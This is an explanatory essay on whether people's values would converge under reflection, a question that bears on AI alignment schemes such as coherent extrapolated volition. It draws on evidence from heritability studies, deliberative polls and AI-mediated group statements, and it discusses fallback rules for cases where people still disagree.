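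A more modest approach would start from evolved moral psychology, such as the seven cooperative behaviours that nearly all societies seem to praise. People rank these behaviours differently, which is the main weakness of such a list. Another problem is that evolution also gave humans tendencies that many of them would disown, such as a taste for revenge. Yudkowsky tries to avoid this second problem by extrapolating only what humans wish they were, not what they are.

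### Which humans?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that researchers who want to align AI with "human values" rarely specify whose. In 2022, he described a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Even with perfect knowledge of all five, the robot might be unable to please them all, because their interests conflict. Evolutionary biologists expect some conflict even between close relatives, and Miller thinks conflict is much deeper between religions, nations and political parties.

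Several readers replied that people still have a lot in common. One wrote that nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death, and another thought it obvious that someone dying of cancer should be saved. Miller answered that people disagree even about research into extending life, since many consider death natural and good, and that a few groups want humanity to die out. But he accepted that people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, and assault as worse than theft. So both sides believe that people share some values, but they disagree about how many decisions those values can settle.

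Miller's essay on the heterogeneity of value types is about the variety of values within one person. Someone may have tastes in food, political loyalties and religious commitments, and an AI might have to treat each kind differently. This variety makes a person's volition harder to extrapolate, but it does not show that people's values differ from one another's.

### From heritable differences to lasting disagreement

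Miller's other argument starts from genetics. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he criticised *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner had proposed as an explanation of how values form. In their view, people learn most of their values from experience, starting from a few simple inborn rewards. Miller considered this too close to the idea that the mind is a blank slate. We can extend his reasoning into an argument against convergence:

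1. Most values that researchers can measure reliably are partly heritable, and growing up in the same home has little effect on many of them.
2. The heritability of many traits rises with age, so genes go on shaping people after childhood.
3. People with different genes would therefore differ in their values even if they had the same upbringing and information.
4. Reflection would therefore not remove their disagreements.

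Miller argues for the first two steps and uses them against shard theory. Only the last two steps matter for coherent extrapolated volition, and they are weaker.

His critics mostly accepted the evidence on heritability but denied that it refutes a theory of learning. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, replied that genes can influence what people find rewarding, and so what they learn to value. He imagines Alice, whose genes make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. She never meets such ideas in her sheltered childhood, but adopts them when she comes across them as an adult. Her authoritarianism is learned, yet a twin study would count it as heritable, and the heritability of authoritarianism would rise with age. Pope added that shard theory does not predict any particular level of heritability, and guessed about 50% for a typical trait. Fuentes and Bird (2022)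 likewise stress that heritability does not measure how much nature contributes compared with nurture.

Miller responded that the dispute about mechanisms leaves out what values evolved to do. This is a reasonable complaint about shard theory, but it does not repair the argument against convergence. Suppose an attitude has a variance of 100, of which 40 is associated with genetic differences. If reflection removed all the other differences, the variance would fall to 40, so heritability would rise from 40% to 100% even though disagreement had shrunk by more than half. The genetic part could shrink too, if genes affect attitudes mainly by steering people towards different friends and books, and reflection exposed everyone to the same arguments.

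Reflection could also increase disagreement. If people's genes determine which arguments they find convincing, hearing every argument might move them further apart. Conservatism was more heritable among the best-informed Minnesota twins, which fits this possibility but does not prove it. We therefore cannot infer from heritability alone whether reflection would bring people together.

A better reason to expect lasting disagreement is that people can accept the same facts and arguments but have different priorities. Suppose Ines and Karl judge assisted dying by how much suffering it relieves and how much pressure it puts on old people. Ines gives relief a weight of 0.6 and pressure a weight of 0.4, and Karl does the reverse. Each person's support is the weighted relief minus the weighted pressure.

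| | Believed relief | Believed pressure | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines before discussion | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Karl before discussion | 4 | 8 | −3.2 |
| Ines after agreeing on the facts | 6 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Karl after agreeing on the facts | 6 | 5 | −0.6 |

Agreeing on the facts reduces the gap between Ines and Karl by 69%, but in a yes-or-no vote Ines still supports assisted dying and Karl still opposes it. If they were choosing how strict the law should be, each would now have to give up much less to compromise.

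### Do people who have reflected agree?

Philosophers call a moral disagreement *radical* if it would persist even in the best conditions for inquiry that humans could hope for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains that nobody knows how much moral disagreement is radical, partly because philosophers do not agree on what counts as a defect in someone's thinking. If strong emotion distorts moral judgement, for example, many disputes are not radical, but some philosophers think emotion can help people see what matters.

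Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths tend to attribute disagreement to factual error, bias or self-interest. Smyth (2021) argues that factual error almost never explains the deeper differences. A possible example is the culture of honour in the American South, where many people accept a harsh response to a minor insult. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett trace this attitude to settlers from herding societies, in which a reputation for violence protected a man's cattle. John Doris and colleagues think Northerners and Southerners could agree on all the facts and still disagree about how to respond to insults. They acknowledge that their case is tentative, since few of the people involved have tried to make their moral beliefs consistent.

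Moral philosophers have tried to reach agreement through deliberation, and they still disagree about whether consequences alone make an action right. Derek Parfit thought it too early to give up hope of agreement, because people have pursued moral reasoning independently of religion for only a short time. Both observations are weak evidence about humanity in general, because philosophers are an unusual group and build careers on defending distinctive positions.

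### Three ways for a discussion to succeed

Nobody can run Yudkowsky's extrapolation, but researchers can let people learn and talk for a few days and see what changes. Three results can look like progress. Suppose five people want schools to spend 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours a month on religion.

| Result of the discussion | Hours wanted afterwards | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 8 |
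| Everyone moves in the same direction | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone endorses a joint statement | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 8 |

With squared loss, the variance is the average loss under the best single rule, so only the third result lowers that loss. In the last row, all five might sincerely agree that children should learn about religion without pressure to believe. That agreement could end a quarrel and rule out some bad policies, but it would not settle the number of hours.

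A fall in variance can also be misleading. If random error makes up 40% of the variance in people's answers and discussion halves the error variance, the total variance falls by a fifth even if nobody's values change.

### Deliberative polls

In a *deliberative poll*, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in moderated small groups, put questions to experts, and answer the survey again. In the best designs, a control group answers both surveys without taking part in the deliberation, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway because of the news or the repeated questions.

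In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) reported on more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing five major issues. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats moved considerably closer together on policy, and they came to dislike each other less.

Individuals can still disagree nearly as much after the gap between parties narrows. If two equally large parties start one standard deviation apart and the gap halves, the total variance falls by only 15%, because most of the disagreement was within the parties. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined variance directly across 21 deliberative polls in *Deliberative Distortions?*. They found that members of a discussion group had only a faint tendency to become more alike, and did not do so routinely.

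The two results are compatible, since the American event focused on issues that divided the parties sharply. Together they suggest that a weekend of discussion can correct opponents' beliefs about an issue and about each other, but leaves most of the variety in people's views. Much longer reflection might do more, but these polls cannot show whether it would.

### Group statements written by a language model

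*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a more direct way to search for agreement, with 5,734 participants. Small groups in the United Kingdom discussed divisive issues such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Each member wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements for the group. A second model predicted how strongly the members would endorse each draft, and the system selected statements likely to win broad approval. The members then criticised the result, and the system revised it. The researchers called the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

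Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56%, where 50% would mean no preference (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026). In the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a lead of about 0.24 points.

The effect on people's opinions matters more for aggregation. Groups were less divided after the mediated discussion but not after only exchanging opinions, so reading other people's views is not enough to explain the change. The group statement might have persuaded people with better reasons, or it might have shown them what the group was expected to think. Neither an immediate change of position nor a high approval rating can distinguish these explanations. Similar results from an online citizens' assembly with a demographically representative British sample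 make a fluke less likely but leave the same ambiguity.

The experiment is also only a partial test of reflection. As *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, the system does not inform participants about the issue, so it cannot show what they would think if they knew more. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines the common ground it seeks as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe them deeply. This kind of agreement is the last row of the table above. The essay suggests that such a system could instead report what a group agrees on and where it still disagrees, which would be more useful to anyone who has to choose a rule.

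Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democracy depends. If people value being heard by their opponents, a statement they approve of without having a conversation gives them only part of what they want.

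### When agreement runs out

A search for shared values can settle a decision only if people agree on enough to choose between the options. Unanimity is rare in large groups, even when nearly everyone accepts a proposal. If each person has an independent 95% chance of accepting it, a group of five will be unanimous 77% of the time, but a group of 100 only 0.6% of the time. A scheme for a whole population therefore needs to accept proposals without unanimous support, and it needs some way to weigh the objections of people who disagree.

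The search for shared values also needs a fallback for everything outside the common core. Arbital's example is two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. Ideally, you bring a kind that both like. If there is none, you could toss a coin to decide whose favourite to bring, provided the other person finds it tolerable. For pizza toppings, the fallback is to let everyone choose their own. A school timetable or a border needs a common decision, so people must return to votes, averages or lotteries, with all their problems.

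Yudkowsky recognised that a majority might still be cruel after reflection. He imagined a case in which 80% of people would, even after extrapolation, allow anyone with enough computing power to create and torture conscious beings. He refused to prevent this with a built-in list of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He suggested that a single person, the "Last Judge", could look at the outcome and stop the process.

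Arbital proposes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would extrapolate the volitions of the project's contributors separately, and use them to decide whether to accept the outcome of extrapolating everyone's. If it was rejected, the AI would repeat the process without those parts of people's volitions that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If the new outcome was also rejected on the basis of the contributors' volitions, the AI would shut down. The safeguard protects a minority only if the contributors share its concerns, and it gives up equal influence just when disagreement is greatest.

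People disagree about whether everyone should have equal influence. Arbital's version counts every living person equally, but a commenter on the page lists other possibilities, such as including future generations or weighting people by their present power. The commenter adds that greater wealth could give everyone a comfortable life but would not end the conflict, because many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and their wishes compete for the same resources.

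A badly chosen fallback can undermine the agreement it is meant to support. Suppose people negotiate over the future, and if they fail to agree, one person drawn at random decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives great power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose 1% of people are like this, and the future they would choose is 100 times as bad for everyone else as a good future is good. Without an agreement, the other 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would do better to give the 1% every resource in exchange for a promise not to hurt anyone. Because of this objection, Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that negotiations should not start from a random dictator.
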